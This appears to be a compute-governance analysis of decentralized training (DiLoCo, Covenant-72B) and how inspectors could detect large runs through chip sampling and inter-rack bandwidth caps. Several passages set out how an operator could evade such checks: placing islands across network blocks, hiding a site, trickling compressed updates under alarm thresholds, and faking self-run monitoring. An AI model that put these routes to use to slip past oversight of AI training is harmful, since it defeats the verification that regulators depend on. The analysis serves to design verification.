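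These recipes can be fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters using only the second change. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another. The paper attributes this to leaving out the first change.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, describes a method that lets islands train at different speeds. A central program collects updates from whichever islands are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. The team compared this method with ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Average scores on text tests were within a point of each other, but the new method averaged 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on image tests.

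In *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight islands of chips across the United States, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions. The run was about as fast as one with all the islands in a single data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, but the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

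The largest of these models is Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 islands took part at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Every 30 steps, each island sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update. Each number sent took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the update was 146 times smaller than one with 32 bits for every number. The island kept what it left out and added most of it to the next update.

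Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on one well-known test (67.1 against 65.6) and lower on another (80.6 against 84.3). But the two models had different training data, and nobody has trained the same 72-billion-parameter model both over the internet and in a data center.

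| Method | Largest model | Islands | Reduction in data exchanged | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 10 billion parameters | 2 | Over 100 times | None visible with 2 islands; 1.1% higher loss with 8 at 2.4 billion |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 2 | 400 times | None visible at 1 billion |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 | About 240 times (simulated) | Under a point on average tests at 9 billion |
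| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 20 | About 4,400 times (calculated) | 5.5% of time lost; effect on quality unknown |

All of these runs are small compared with the thresholds in compute rules. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, a twentieth of the proposed US threshold. The hypothetical run has 63 times as many chips.

### Runs over several sites

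Large companies already train across buildings, mainly because of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data centre, and Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training* describe large jobs that fill most of one data centre, or several data centres on the same power grid.

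Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres that could share one training run, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). These companies can lay enough fibre between their own sites to avoid needing the most extreme methods of reducing bandwidth. Epoch AI has also sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, however, it expects developers to expand single sites to several gigawatts first.

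*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs like these, which one organisation coordinates, from runs like Covenant-72B, which pool the chips of many owners. A verifier can ask a single organisation for a list of its sites, but would have to find the owners in a pooled run one by one.

### One copy of the model

DiLoCo still needs fast links inside each island. Each island trains a complete copy of the model, and the chips that share that copy exchange data many times per step. The hardware for one copy is therefore the smallest block that has to stay together.

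Its size depends mostly on memory. In ordinary training, each parameter usually needs four numbers: the weight, its latest correction, and two running averages that guide the next change. At four bytes each, that is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB for a model with a trillion parameters.

The first NVL72 racks, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, have about 13.5 TB of fast memory each, so one copy takes two racks, or 144 chips. The newer Vera Rubin racks have about 20 TB, and one might be enough if the calculation's intermediate results also fit. DiLoCo adds two numbers per parameter, but the servers can keep most of them in slower memory. Douillard and colleagues calculate that Streaming DiLoCo needs only 2% more fast memory for a model with 100 billion parameters.

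Developers can shrink the block by storing numbers in fewer bits. They can also split one copy of the model over slower links, and IBTimes UK's *From Centralised Data Centers to Decentralised AI Training* reports that recent systems often combine this with DiLoCo. For now, though, a large run on this hardware is likely to fill whole racks, even if the racks are far apart.

### The effect on sampling

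The operator could split the hypothetical run into 20 islands, as many as Covenant-72B had, and put seven racks in each of the verifier's 20 network blocks. This arrangement would cancel the benefit of spreading the sample across blocks. Each island would fit in one pod of eight racks. Using eight islands placed across block boundaries would work almost as well for the operator.

The baseline of 22 draws for 90% detection still applies because it does not assume the chips are contiguous. The number of draws falls if slow links waste computing time and the operator adds chips to finish on schedule.

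| Efficiency compared with an ordinary run | Chips needed | Run share q | Draws for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,080 | 10% | 22 |
| 94.5% (as in Covenant-72B) | 10,667 | 10.6% | 21 |
| 82% (as in INTELLECT-1) | 12,278 | 12.2% | 18 |
| 50% | 20,160 | 20% | 11 |

The last row is an illustration. The other rows include only the time lost to communication, so a loss in quality would raise q further.

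Splitting the run among sites has the opposite effect, because it lowers q at each one. As with a run split among several owners, the verifier should sample from the combined chips of all the sites. If the operator puts a quarter of the run at each of four sites of 100,800 chips, q is 2.5% and a 90% chance of detection takes 91 draws across all four.

An unlisted site is harder to deal with. Covenant-72B's islands needed upload speeds of only about 110 megabits per second, so an operator could connect a hidden building to a run without special cables. Inspectors could still find the part of the run at the listed sites, but not the part in the hidden building.

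### Caps on the links between racks

A verifier could make the links too slow even for DiLoCo, instead of adapting the sample to slow-link training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces this idea to the Fixed Set, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. A Fixed Set is a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips. The limits that Scher and Thiergart propose around groups of 128 chips follow the same principle.

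A bandwidth cap can separate training from text generation because copies of a model that answer users don't need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. In ordinary training, each copy would send and receive 1.3 TB of corrections every step, or roughly 100 gigabytes per second. A rack of 72 chips generating text needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, even if each chip produces 10,000 tokens per second.

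Bandwidth caps would make the rack, or a small pod, the natural unit of verification, because a job confined to one can't become very large. At the speed of an H100, a rack of 72 chips would take more than four years to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a pod of 576 would take about 200 days. Chips ten times as fast would cut those times to about five months for the rack and three weeks for the pod, so caps around pods would soon be too loose for a rule at that threshold.

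Inspectors could then sample the caps as well as the chips. If an operator had to bypass the caps on 140 of the 1,400 racks, inspectors who tested 22 racks at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one bypass.

### The test on two nodes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in a project supervised by MIRI's Scher. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. In their basic comparison, training averaged about 1 GB/s and text generation about 10 KB/s, a 100,000-fold difference. Image generation came closest to the proposed cap of 1 MB/s, with peaks of 700 KB/s, while video generation sent less because it spends longer computing between bursts.

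They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which was far above the cap and set off the alarm.

The test used only four chips, far fewer than a real facility would have, and the software took a reading only every 15 seconds. The operator would run that software on its own machines, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivial to fake. They mention a separate prototype by the company Amodo that limits bandwidth in hardware at the tray level. Loading a model into a rack also exceeds the bandwidth cap, so they suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the weights belong to a permitted model.

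Caps reveal less about an operator's business than network taps do, because they depend only on the amount of traffic. Operators could encrypt all of that traffic.

### Compression against the caps

The main objection is that better compression could bring training below the cap. The test used a basic version of DiLoCo, without Covenant-72B's compression. That compression would shrink an update for an 8-billion-parameter model to about 220 megabytes, which would take less than four minutes to send at 1 MB/s. Nine such updates an hour would stay under the test's second alarm, set at 2 gigabytes per hour. An operator could therefore send the updates slowly and trigger neither alarm.

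A model that small fits inside one rack anyway. The compressed update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes. The table shows how much slower training would be if each copy of the model fitted in one capped rack, each step took ten seconds, and the chips waited for every exchange to finish.

| Steps between exchanges | Computing time | Slowdown at 10 MB/s | Slowdown at 1 MB/s |
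|---|---|---|---|
| 30, as in Covenant-72B | 5 minutes | 10 times | 92 times |
| 500, as in DiLoCo | 83 minutes | 1.5 times | 6.5 times |

The top row supports the claim by Sarbakysh and Moskvin that reasonable caps could slow training by a factor of about 100. The bottom row is less reassuring, but it combines two savings that nobody has shown to work together at this size. Lidin and colleagues warn that less frequent exchanges make the model worse. The table also includes only the data a rack sends. In Covenant-72B, each island downloaded the updates of all the others, so a cap on incoming traffic would slow the run much further.

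Lowering the cap is difficult because a busy rack may already need more than 1 MB/s to serve text. Caps work better alongside sampling. A tenfold slowdown would force the operator to use all 100,800 chips to finish the hypothetical run on time, and a single draw would detect it. A 6.5-fold slowdown would raise q to 65%, and three draws would be enough for a 90% chance of detection. An operator who accepted a longer run instead would face more rounds of inspection.

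Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. Most of its hardware generates text, which takes little bandwidth to send, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether caps would stop this kind of training. The trainer must send new weights to the other racks. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take 11.6 days to cross a 1 MB/s link, so frequent full updates would be impossible. But some methods change only a small fraction of the weights, and sending just those changes could be much faster. Random inspection of chips would still have its baseline chance of finding such a run, because it doesn't depend on how much data leaves a rack.
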